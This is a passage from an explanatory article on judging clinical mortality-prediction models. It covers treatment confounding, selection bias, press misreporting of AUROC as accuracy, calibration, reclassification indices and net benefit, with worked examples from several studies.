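The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but the team could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, because doctors treat pregnant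 women more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that people can inspect. It adds up a separate curve for each fact and for a few pairs of facts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each curve f shows how the risk changes with one variable, such as age, or with two together, such as age and cancer. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843), so they lost no accuracy by keeping the model readable. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care.

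Withdrawing treatment in intensive care can cause the opposite distortion, because a model trained on the resulting deaths can learn to treat whatever made the doctors pessimistic as deadly in itself.

The telltale sign of a treatment effect is that a well-known danger appears to protect patients, but readers can see this only if the paper publishes the model's weights or curves. If it doesn't, they can ask whether acting on the prediction would take away care that the training patients received. A model used to prompt a conversation about a patient's wishes carries much less of this risk than one used to decide who goes home.

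### Patients and deaths missing from the records

Selection bias arises when the patients in a study differ from the patients the model is meant for. It can begin with the choice of database. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that one patient may use several hospitals and clinics, so the records from any one site may lack critical events.

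Researchers often keep only patients with plenty of data, but sick people have more data than healthy ones. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this difference in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade patients' health before an operation, with class 1 for healthy people and class 4 for those with a life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A study that requires, say, five days of results will lose most of its healthy patients, so its death rate will be higher than that of the hospital as a whole.

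*Prediction of Mortality in Surgical Intensive Care Unit Patients* (2021) describes such a trade-off. The researchers excluded many patients because essential values were missing, and accepted a less representative group in return for a more accurate model. The accuracy they report applies only to patients with complete data, but a hospital using the model would also have to treat patients with missing values.

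Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues made their predictions at the end of the first day, so they excluded stays of a day or less. That removed 8.2 million of 51.1 million admissions (16%), including patients who died within hours of arriving. The choice is reasonable, but we can't judge from the result how well the model would identify the most urgent cases.

Selecting the wrong patients by mistake can affect a study as much as excluding patients deliberately. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared an automatic selection of pneumonia patients with a reliable reference set. The two mostly matched, but errors in a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially.

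Deaths can be missing from medical records too. A hospital usually knows when a patient dies on its own wards, but it may never learn of a death at home a month later. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (2019) compared health records of patients with advanced lung cancer with a more complete source of death dates. Among patients whose deaths were missing from the health records, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. They had apparently dropped out of follow-up because they were dying. The missing deaths inflated estimated median survival by about half a month in one treatment group, and by 3.3 months in a simulation in which the records captured only 63.4% of deaths.

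If a study counts patients whose deaths after discharge went unrecorded as survivors, a correct prediction of death is scored as a false alarm, whether it came from a doctor or a model. A model trained on such data may even assign a low risk of death to very frail patients who go home. Counting only deaths in hospital avoids the missing data but changes the outcome being predicted, because a patient who dies in a hospice two days after leaving hospital then counts as a survivor.

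Linking patient records to death registers, as in the coronary artery disease study, largely solves the problem. Harris and colleagues combined hospital records with state death records to find deaths within 30 days. A careful paper names its source of death dates, includes a flow chart of exclusions and, ideally, compares the excluded patients with those included.

### The models that missed 66% of test cases

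Even a complete database contains few patients with the most extreme readings, so an ordinary test set can't show how a model handles them. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (March 2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues used artificial patients to test this. They trained several kinds of model on public intensive care records to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of measurements. According to the abstract, the models failed to recognise 66% of the "injuries" in the artificial cases.

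For nearly all of these cases, the researchers started from the records of five real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs. They replaced one or more measurements, such as blood pressure, breathing rate or blood glucose, with other values from the range in the database, and left the rest of the record unchanged. They made other cases by changing scores for consciousness. For another 12, they started from the records of three more survivors and used an algorithm to worsen the recorded condition step by step. In total, they made 177,507 cases.

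Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases. The researchers labelled the other 177,489 using published normal ranges, and counted a case as a death if its vital signs stayed at dangerous levels. A model missed such a case if it predicted a risk below its threshold, which was 22% in the tests of single vital signs. The models varied widely around the average of 66%. The table shows the share of cases that each of three models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network for data that arrive in sequence, and the channel-wise version first processes each measurement separately.

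| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement at a dangerous level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several at dangerous levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual worsening (12 cases) | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Logistic regression did so badly with several measurements partly because it has a single weight for each input. If a low temperature raises the predicted risk, a high one must lower it, even though both can be dangerous. The transformer, a more recent type of network, responded to more of the dangerous values, but still not to very slow breathing or very high temperatures. Training the LSTM on extra artificial examples of patients who died, or giving more weight to the real ones, brought little improvement.

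These are real weaknesses, but the 66% is a share of test cases the researchers created, not of patients. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), said that "66 percent of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed" if hospitals used current models. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* also described the figure as a share of injuries, though it explained that the researchers had altered patient data to create the cases. The study can't show what share hospitals would miss, because the researchers chose how many of each kind of case to create, and nobody knows how often such patients occur.

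Some of the artificial cases may hardly ever occur. The researchers criticise the LSTM's prediction for a patient who speaks normally but doesn't open their eyes or move in response to anything, a combination few doctors will ever see. They measured how unusual the cases were with the Wasserstein distance, which is larger the more two sets of values differ. The distance from the training data was 12.4 for the ordinary test patients and 33.4 for the artificial cases with several altered measurements. The researchers say they somewhat expected poor results for this reason, but argue that the failures are still unacceptable because such conditions could arise in real patients.

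The labels are also questionable. Nobody died in these cases, and in a real intensive care unit many patients with a dangerous reading survive because staff treat it. A model trained on their records may predict a low risk for the same reason the pneumonia models did for people with asthma. It would still be a poor alarm, but it could be right about how many such patients die under treatment. The tests of dangerous vital signs also contained no safe cases, so a model that flagged every patient would have scored 100%.

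The study didn't compare these models with clinicians, so it doesn't show that doctors predict death better. Pias and colleagues suggest that hospitals could apply simple medical rules before using a model, so that a patient with an obviously dangerous reading never depends on its prediction. But they warn that such rules are hard to write for measurements that change from hour to hour.

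## Reading accuracy figures

An AUROC of 0.85 means that, given one randomly chosen patient who died and one who survived, the model has about an 85% chance of giving the higher risk score to the one who died. Journalists often report this as "85% accurate", which is wrong even when the study is sound, because the figure describes pairs of patients, whereas a doctor has to assess each patient individually, without knowing that one of two will die.

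How often a model is right about individual patients depends on the threshold and the base rate, and the AUROC doesn't include either. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves of the same width among patients who die and patients who survive. If the AUROC is 0.85, sensitivity and specificity are both 77% at the threshold where they are equal. The model is then right for 77% of patients at any base rate, but false alarms make up a much larger share of its alarms when deaths are rare. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

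| Base rate | Deaths flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Patients for whom "nobody will die" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 of 500 | 115 | 77% | 500 |
| 10% | 77 of 100 | 207 | 27% | 900 |
| 2% | 15 of 20 | 225 | 6% | 980 |

The last row is the realistic one for a model that covers a whole hospital, since about 2% of patients admitted to American hospitals die there.

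### The 85% from Johns Hopkins

The study of surgical patients by Harris and colleagues came from Johns Hopkins University, whose press release gave the accuracy of their best model as 85%. This model, called the fusion model, combines a heart tracing (electrocardiogram, or ECG) from before the operation with age, sex, type of admission, recorded illnesses and the six parts of the Revised Cardiac Risk Index. The researchers mainly compared the model with that index. No doctor made a prediction, although the title of Technology Networks' *AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Doctors* implies that doctors did.

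The fusion model's AUROCs are the same in the November 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper in the British Journal of Anaesthesia. They are 0.858 for in-hospital heart attack, 0.899 for in-hospital death, and 0.835 for a composite of in-hospital heart attack, in-hospital stroke, or death within 30 days.

None of these rounds to 85%. The closest match is the model's sensitivity for the composite outcome, since the model flagged 2,090 of the 2,445 admissions with a complication. The 85% may therefore be this sensitivity or a loosely rounded AUROC. The model was right for 66% of patients, so the 85% is not that share.

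The next table scales the preprint's figures for the composite outcome to 1,000 admissions, 66 of which had a complication. The index flags patients with at least two points, and the models flag those with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

| Method | AUROC | Complications flagged, of 66 | False alarms | Right for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No one will have a complication" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 934 |
| Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 0.668 | 34 | 247 | 721 |
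| ECG alone | 0.717 | 56 | 541 | 449 |
| Recorded illnesses alone | 0.773 | 55 | 448 | 541 |
| Fusion model | 0.835 | 56 | 332 | 658 |

By plain accuracy, the best method is to predict nothing, and the fusion model is worse than the index it was meant to improve on. The reason is in the formula:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

With a base rate of 6.6%, specificity gets 93.4% of the weight. A method can miss every complication and still score very well.

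Plain accuracy also treats a missed complication and a false alarm as equally bad. Compared with the index, the fusion model flags 22 more complications and raises 85 more false alarms, so it classifies 63 fewer patients correctly. But most surgeons would still watch 85 extra patients closely to have warning of 22 more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Using a 5% threshold implies accepting up to 19 false alarms for each complication flagged, and the fusion model raises about six per complication. Net benefit, which weights false alarms by those odds, puts the model ahead of both the index and the rule that flags no one.

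The model's accuracy is therefore low largely because the threshold is low. If the researchers had wanted the highest possible accuracy, they would have set the threshold near 50%. The model's accuracy would then have been about 93%, but it would have flagged very few patients and been of little use to a hospital.

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged admissions that had a complication, deserves more attention. It was only 14.5% for the fusion model, against 12.1% for the index. That may be good enough for deciding who gets extra monitoring, but it is far too low for telling patients they will probably have a complication.

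A model's AUROC doesn't determine its positive predictive value. The fusion model has its lowest AUROC but its highest positive predictive value for the composite outcome. Its AUROC for heart attack is higher, but only 8.5% of the patients it flags have one, because heart attacks are about a quarter as common as complications of any kind.

### The same mistake in 2018, 2019 and 2023

In 2018, researchers at Google described models trained on the full records of patients at two American hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues later used this study as a benchmark for their model based on hospital charges. The Google models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95, which is very good, but news reports described it as 95% accuracy. An accuracy of 95% would have been poor, because predicting that every patient will survive is correct for about 98% of hospital patients.

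The 2019 example is a model that used ECGs to predict death from any cause within a year. It came from Geisinger, the American health system behind the heart ultrasound study mentioned earlier. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019) gives an average AUROC of 0.85, based on 1,775,926 tracings. In *Medical AI can now predict survival rates*, Gardner wrote that the algorithm "successfully predicted patient survival in 85% of cases". Gardner was warning readers about bias and unexplained predictions, so even sceptics make this mistake.

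In the Geisinger paper, the AUROC was still 0.84 among 297,548 tracings that doctors had read as normal. This result is more interesting than the 85% figure because it suggests that ECGs contain information about survival that doctors don't normally report, though it doesn't show how well those doctors would have predicted death.

*Electrocardiographic deep learning for predicting post-procedural mortality* (Ouyang, Theurer and colleagues, 2023) describes PreOpNet, a Cedars-Sinai model that predicts death after a procedure from a single ECG. PreOpNet had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the Revised Cardiac Risk Index. HealthDay reported that the AI was "83% correct" and had beaten the index's "67% accuracy".

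The test set had 5,929 procedures and 91 deaths. Calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities, the model's accuracy was about 87% and the index's was about 93%. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been 98.5% accurate. HealthDay's percentages were therefore too low for both methods, and the correct ones would have shown that the index was more accurate. The model still ranked patients much better. Of the patients it flagged, 6% died, compared with 3% of those flagged by the index.

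HealthDay also described all the procedures as heart surgery. Cedars-Sinai had said in its release that they included other major operations and minimally invasive procedures with a catheter or endoscope.

Readers can often catch this mistake by subtracting the death rate from 100%, which gives the accuracy of a rule that predicts no deaths. If 2% of patients die, that rule is 98% accurate. When a report praises a model but gives a lower accuracy for it, the number is probably an AUROC or a sensitivity, or the researchers chose a low threshold on purpose.

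### Where the improvement came from

A higher AUROC doesn't show which part of a model was responsible. News coverage of the Johns Hopkins study emphasised the ECG, but the researchers also tested simpler models, whose AUROCs give mixed support for that emphasis.

| Method | Heart attack | Death in hospital | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 0.766 | 0.736 | 0.668 |
| ECG alone | 0.791 | 0.761 | 0.717 |
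| Recorded illnesses alone | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.773 |
| Fusion model | 0.858 | 0.899 | 0.835 |

For the composite outcome, the fusion model's AUROC is 0.167 higher than the index's. A model that uses only a list of recorded illnesses, with no ECG, achieves 0.105 of that gain, or nearly two thirds. Some of this gain may be due to leakage from the diagnosis codes.

The other 0.062 can't be credited to the ECG alone, because the fusion model also adds age, sex, the parts of the index and whether the admission was an emergency, all of which could help predict death after surgery. To isolate the ECG's contribution, Harris and colleagues would have needed to include a model with all the clinical facts and no ECG in their comparison, and they didn't.

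The ECG alone did significantly better than the index only for the composite outcome. The p-value was 0.150 for heart attack and 0.807 for death in hospital. The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that all the ECG models ranked patients significantly better than the index. The journal version's abstract correctly limits that claim to the fusion model.

Even the ECG model's accuracy may partly reflect doctors' judgement. If a patient had several tracings before surgery, the researchers used the highest predicted risk. Patients with more tracings therefore had more chances of a high score, and doctors probably order more tracings for patients who worry them.

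Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. The fusion model's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.929 for planned admissions and 0.835 for emergencies. The overall figure of 0.899 partly reflects the model's ranking of emergency patients as higher risk than planned ones, which any surgeon could do. A hospital that wants to rank its emergency patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.835.

### Relative improvements

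Press releases often describe a gain as a percentage without explaining what it is a percentage of. The improvement from the index to the fusion model, for the same composite outcome in the same patients, could be reported in any of these ways:

| What changed | Index | Fusion model | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.668 | 0.835 | 25% better |
| AUROC above guessing (0.5) | 0.168 | 0.335 | Twice as good |
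| Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 | 332 | 165 | Half as many errors |
| Sensitivity | 51.6% | 85.5% | 66% better |
| Positive predictive value | 12.1% | 14.5% | 20% better |
| Specificity | 73.6% | 64.5% | 12% worse |

All of these are arithmetically correct. Comparing the number of wrongly ordered pairs is probably the fairest way to describe ranking, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and the maximum is 1. But readers need the two original numbers to understand any of the claims.

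凤凰网's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports on a Copenhagen model that predicts death from photographs of emergency patients' faces. It quotes the senior author, Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, as saying that the model was 34% better than an early warning score at predicting early death, but it doesn't give the measure used or the early warning score's own result. If the score had an AUROC of 0.70, a 34% higher AUROC would be 0.94, which is excellent. If the model instead ranked 34% fewer pairs of patients in the wrong order, its AUROC would be 0.80. A positive predictive value that rose from 3% to 4% would also be about 34% better.

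Relative risks can mislead in the same way. HealthDay reported that high-risk patients in the Cedars-Sinai study had a nine-fold increased risk of dying. Based on the published sensitivity and specificity, about 6 in 100 patients flagged as high risk died, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of the others. About 94% of the flagged patients therefore survived, despite the large relative risk.

### Reclassification and precision-recall figures

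Researchers who want to show that a new model improves on an old score sometimes report a net reclassification index. For patients who had the outcome, it takes the share whom the new model moved to a higher risk group and subtracts the share it moved to a lower one. For the other patients, it does the reverse. The index is the sum:

(up − down, among patients with the outcome) + (down − up, among patients without it)

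The net reclassification improvement (NRI) ranges from −2 to 2, so a value of 0.29 doesn't mean that the model improved the classification of 29% of patients. With only two groups, high and low risk, the NRI equals the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity. For the composite outcome, the fusion model gained 0.34 in sensitivity and lost 0.09 in specificity, so its NRI was 0.25. This sum doesn't account for there being 14 times as many patients without a complication as with one, so a small loss in specificity means many false alarms.

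The values that Harris and colleagues published don't match their own table of high-risk and low-risk patients:

| Model and outcome | Published value | Value from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion model, composite | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| ECG alone, composite | 0.267 | 0.01 |
| Fusion model, heart attack | 0.706 | 0.05 |

The fusion model flagged 339 of the 584 heart attack cases, compared with 412 for the index, so its small net gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The researchers may have used finer risk groups than the table does, which would explain their higher values. But a doctor who acts on the 5% threshold would get the much smaller gain.

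A continuous version of the index counts every change in predicted risk, however small. For major heart complications and deaths combined, Ouyang and colleagues report a continuous index of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.68) and an index of 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.18) when patients are split into two risk groups. The second result is not statistically significant. A press officer could quote the first figure as a clear success, even though the second is closer to what a hospital would notice if it treated patients by risk group.

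Precision-recall figures are more useful when the outcome is rare. Precision is positive predictive value, and recall is sensitivity. Researchers plot one against the other at every threshold and report the area under the curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity. A ROC curve uses the fusion model's 332 false alarms as a share of the patients without a complication (36%), while precision reflects their share of all the flags a doctor sees (86%).

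Guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the base rate, not 0.5, so a low number can still be a good result. For death in hospital, the fusion model's area was 0.192 and the index's was 0.050, while guessing would score 0.022. For the composite outcome, the fusion model's area was 0.304, while guessing would score 0.066. Relative to guessing, the model therefore did better for death in hospital, even though the area was smaller. Comparing these areas across outcomes or hospitals with different base rates is usually a mistake.

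### Favourable thresholds and margins of error

A sensitivity figure means little without the number of patients flagged. Harris and colleagues retrained PreOpNet's design on their own patients and applied the same 5% threshold. The retrained model flagged 99.9% of the admissions with a complication, but also 99.7% of those without one.

Less extreme mismatches are harder to spot. In the Cedars-Sinai study, the researchers meant to compare the model's top 15% of patients with the index's top 15%. But the figures in their main table imply that the model flagged about 14% of procedures and the index only about 6%. The model's sensitivity for death was 57%, compared with 12% for the index. Part of that gap comes from the model flagging more than twice as many procedures.

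A rough correction is to flag extra patients at random until the index has flagged as many as the model. The index's sensitivity would then be about 19%, still far below the model's 57%. This deliberately weakens the index, since a hospital would choose the extra patients by their scores. In the Johns Hopkins study, the same correction raises the index's sensitivity for the composite outcome from 52% to 59%, compared with 85% for the fusion model. In both studies, the difference in the number of patients flagged exaggerated the model's lead, but the model would probably still have led without it.

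The choice of cut-off can still reverse a result. For major heart complications and deaths combined, the main Cedars-Sinai table gives sensitivities of 41% for the model and 10% for the index. In the reclassification analysis, the index classed 1,190 procedures as high risk, about three times the number that scored above 2. In that analysis, the model flagged seven fewer events than the index, though it also flagged 654 fewer procedures. The difference between the analyses seems to come from whether a score of exactly 2 counts as high risk, and the paper uses both definitions.

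Confidence intervals show how much a figure might vary by chance, and their width depends mainly on the number of deaths or complications. The Cedars-Sinai researchers had 112,794 ECGs, but their test set had only 91 deaths, so the 95% interval for the model's AUROC ran from 0.79 to 0.87. Among planned procedures, where doctors have the most time to change the plan, there were 15 deaths, and the AUROC was 0.80 with an interval of 0.67 to 0.92. The model could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent for these procedures.

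A narrow interval doesn't rule out other problems. With 2,445 complications, the interval for the fusion model's composite AUROC was only 0.827 to 0.843, but it would be just as narrow if leakage had inflated the result.

When two models make predictions for the same patients, their intervals can overlap even though one model is clearly better, so the reader should look for a test of the difference. In a second analysis, Harris and colleagues trained their models on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. For heart attack, the fusion model had an AUROC of 0.865 (0.826 to 0.900) and the index had 0.827 (0.779 to 0.870). These intervals overlap, but the researchers report a p-value of 0.002 for the difference.

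The index's figures for heart attack look like a copying error, because they match those of the recorded-illness model in every column. The index's specificity is also 0.907 for heart attack, compared with about 0.80 for the other two outcomes, although it flags the same patients whatever the outcome. Its true AUROC for heart attack in those years is therefore unknown. The fusion model's lead over the index might be real despite the overlap, but its size is also unknown.

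## Checking calibration and usefulness for decisions

A hospital that watches every surgical patient with a predicted risk above 5% needs that 5% to be roughly right. The AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers have to check calibration separately, and then work out whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm.

### How researchers measure calibration

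The simplest calibration check compares the observed number of deaths with the expected number, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. Dividing the observed number by the expected number gives the observed-to-expected ratio. On average, the model overestimates risk if this ratio is below 1 and underestimates it if the ratio is above 1.

Two further measures come from a regression that relates the outcomes to the model's own predictions. With logit(p) standing for log(p / (1 − p)), it has the form

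logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

To find the calibration intercept, researchers fix b at 1 and estimate a. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high on average. To find the calibration slope, they estimate a and b together and report b, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if the slope is 0.63 and a is 0, predictions of 90% and 10% correspond to real risks of 80% and 20%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average.

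A calibration plot has predicted risk on one axis and the observed death rate on the other, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Researchers either sort patients into groups by predicted risk, often ten of equal size, or fit a smooth curve. The plot can reveal a model that overestimates some risks and underestimates others, even if the total numbers of predicted and observed deaths match. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients*, researchers in Dhaka predicted deaths at each hospital with a model trained on data from the others. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risks, the average prediction was 12.9%, and 15.6% died. In the highest tenth, the figures were 83.0% and 78.8%. These predictions were slightly too extreme, which is consistent with the calibration slope of 0.911, although its 95% confidence interval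 just included 1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. It reflects calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on the base rate. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them die, but 0.09 when 10% die. A Brier score therefore means little without that baseline. In *Cardiac troponin T and 28-day mortality in traumatic brain injury*, five machine learning models scored between 0.155 and 0.186, while the baseline was 0.191. The model that scored 0.186 was only about 3% better than giving every patient the same risk.

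The table shows what each measure detects by comparing three altered versions of the invented model for 100 patients with the original, whose predicted risks matched the death rates exactly.

| Version | Predicted risks | AUROC | Observed-to-expected | Intercept | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40%, 20%, 5%, 2% | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.075 |
| Doubled | 80%, 40%, 10%, 4% | 0.82 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
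| Too extreme | 60%, 15%, 3%, 0.8% | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.080 |
| Same for everyone | 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | – | 0.090 |

The doubled version ranks patients far better than giving everyone a 10% risk, but its Brier score is worse. The too-extreme version predicts the right number of deaths, so its observed-to-expected ratio and calibration intercept look perfect, but the fault is visible in its calibration slope.

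A perfect calibration plot can hide errors within groups of patients. Suppose equal numbers of men and women get a predicted risk of 10%, but 15% of the men and 5% of the women die. Overall, 10% die, so the point for these patients is on the diagonal, and only separate plots for men and women would show the problem.

### Overfitting and new hospitals

An overfitted model's predictions are more spread out than the real risks, so its calibration slope is usually below 1. Researchers can detect this with patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The observed-to-expected ratio is of little use for those patients, because the average prediction will normally match their death rate.

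The ratio matters much more at a new hospital, where patients, treatments and death rates may differ. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing narrowed heart arteries that had both faults. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Another team tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44% had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there. The intercept was −1.04, which means that the odds of disease were on average about a third of those predicted, and the slope was 0.63. A reader therefore can't tell from the base rates alone whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk.

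A poorly calibrated model can be less useful than one that ranks patients slightly worse. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British models that predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. Other researchers had tested both models on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 compared with 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

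Calibration can also get worse over time as treatment improves. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, the developers of one established family of American heart surgery scores re-estimate them periodically for this reason. A new model may therefore look better calibrated than an old score only because its training data are more recent.

### What recalibration can fix

Researchers can correct many of these faults with the same regression. They estimate a and b from patients at the new hospital, then use the formula to convert every later prediction. In the invented example, this changes the too-extreme predictions of 60%, 15%, 3% and 0.8% to about 44%, 16%, 6% and 2%, which are much closer to the actual risks. If the predictions are too high or too low overall, adjusting only a may be enough.

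Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients by predicted risk, so it can't improve the AUROC. Recalibration also needs enough local deaths to estimate the correction. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, but the Cedars-Sinai study of surgical patients had only 91 deaths in its test set. Researchers should check the corrected model on other patients, because it will look well calibrated on the ones they used to correct it.

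A single correction for a whole hospital can still leave errors for particular diseases. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, studied 50,380 American patients in 17 diagnosis groups, with death rates from 1.7% for coronary bypass surgery to 22.1% for cardiac arrest. They trained models on all the groups together and then adjusted them for each diagnosis. The adjustment hardly changed the AUROC of a model built from decision trees, which stayed the same for diagnoses such as stroke (0.90) and cardiac arrest (0.92). But the adjusted models generally gave risks closer to the observed death rates than models recalibrated on all patients at once, especially when the starting model was a regression.

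### Checking doctors' calibration

Researchers can measure doctors' calibration only if the doctors gave probabilities, as they did in the SUPPORT study and in the kidney injury study in Leuven. If the doctors answered yes or no, researchers can only compare the number of patients flagged with the number who died. At City of Hope, clinicians flagged about 14% of cases and 15% of patients died, but this doesn't show whether 30% of patients died when clinicians privately put their risk of death at 30%.

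Even when doctors give probabilities, the comparison may unfairly favour the model, because a model trained or recalibrated at a hospital has already been adjusted to the hospital's death rate, while the doctors' estimates have not been corrected. Recalibrating the doctors' percentages with the same regression could remove much of the model's advantage when the doctors consistently overestimate risk, as they did in Leuven. The uncorrected estimates are still worth reporting because they are what patients and families hear.

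### Random forests that ranked well but gave poor risks

Steele and colleagues measured calibration as well as ranking in their study of coronary artery disease. They plotted each patient's predicted risk of death within five years against what happened to that patient, drew a smooth curve, and measured the area a between the curve and the diagonal. Their calibration score is 1 − a. The area is roughly the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the whole risk scale, so a score of 0.93 means an average gap of about 7 percentage points.

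A model using only the patient's age scored 0.935 for calibration. The best calibrated model, a Cox regression with 155 variables, scored 0.966. The random forests ranked patients about as well as the Cox models but were clearly worse calibrated. The forest with 27 variables scored 0.098 lower than the 27-variable Cox model with missing values filled in, and the forest with 98 variables scored 0.086 lower than that same Cox model. Since no model scored above 0.966, neither forest can have scored above 0.88, so both gave less reliable risk estimates than the model using only age.

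The paper reports a calibration score of 0.075 for the elastic net, which had the best C-index. This needs correcting, because the paper's stated scale runs from 0.5 to 1 and a figure caption calls the model well calibrated. The 0.075 is probably the difference between the score and 1, which would make the score 0.925, about the same as for age alone.

The researchers left out patients whose follow-up ended before five years but kept those who died within that time, so the observed death rates were too high. This affected every model, so the differences between models are more trustworthy than their individual scores.

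### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether a model's flags would lead to better decisions:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who don't, n is the total number of patients, and p is the threshold.

The threshold reflects how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Suppose that acting brings a benefit B to a patient who would have the outcome, and a harm H to one who wouldn't. When a patient's risk equals the threshold p, a doctor should be indifferent between acting and not acting, so pB = (1 − p)H, and H/B = p / (1 − p). At a threshold of 5%, this ratio is 1/19, so one missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms. At 50%, the two errors are equally bad, and plain accuracy counts them equally at every threshold.

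The next table applies the formula, with a threshold of 5%, to the surgical patients from the Johns Hopkins study by Harris and colleagues. The first four columns of figures are per 1,000 admissions.

| Method | Complications flagged | False alarms | False alarms ÷ 19 | Right for | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 934 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 66 | 934 | 49 | 66 | 0.017 |
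| Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 34 | 247 | 13 | 721 | 0.021 |
| ECG alone | 56 | 542 | 29 | 448 | 0.027 |
| Recorded illnesses alone | 55 | 448 | 24 | 541 | 0.031 |
| Fusion model | 56 | 332 | 17 | 658 | 0.039 |

The fusion model classifies fewer patients correctly than the index but has nearly twice its net benefit. The difference of 0.018 is equivalent to flagging 18 more complications per 1,000 admissions without more false alarms. That is one for every 56 admissions, so a hospital can compare the benefit of flagging one more complication with the cost of running the model on 56 patients, which is probably low if the patients already have ECGs.

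The comparison is a little unfair to the index, because a score of two points doesn't correspond to a 5% risk. The index did only slightly better than flagging everyone, which suggests that a hospital willing to accept 19 false alarms per complication should use a lower cut-off. The risks predicted by the fusion model may also be too high for some patients, because the researchers used the highest prediction from each patient's ECGs.

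Poor calibration can make a model harmful even if it ranks patients well. At a threshold of 30%, the original invented model flags ten patients, four of whom die, and its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.06 × 3/7, or 0.014. The doubled version flags 30 patients, eight of whom die, and its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.22 × 3/7, or −0.014. Both have an AUROC of 0.82, but the hospital would do better to flag no one than to use the doubled version.

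### Recommended practice and what studies report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends reporting four essentials: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

The group prefers measures that are "proper", which means that wrong probabilities can't score better on average than the true ones. An earlier version of the guidance, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, shows why with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In a test on 894 women, 23% more had cancer than the model predicted. Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate, but most summary measures based on classifying patients, such as plain accuracy, got worse. Recalibration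 had raised the predicted risks, which put more women above the 10% threshold. More cancers were caught, but there were also more false alarms, and plain accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer.

The group also advises against replacing the AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve when deaths are rare, because the precision-recall curve ignores true negatives. Researchers can still report positive predictive value alongside the four essentials.

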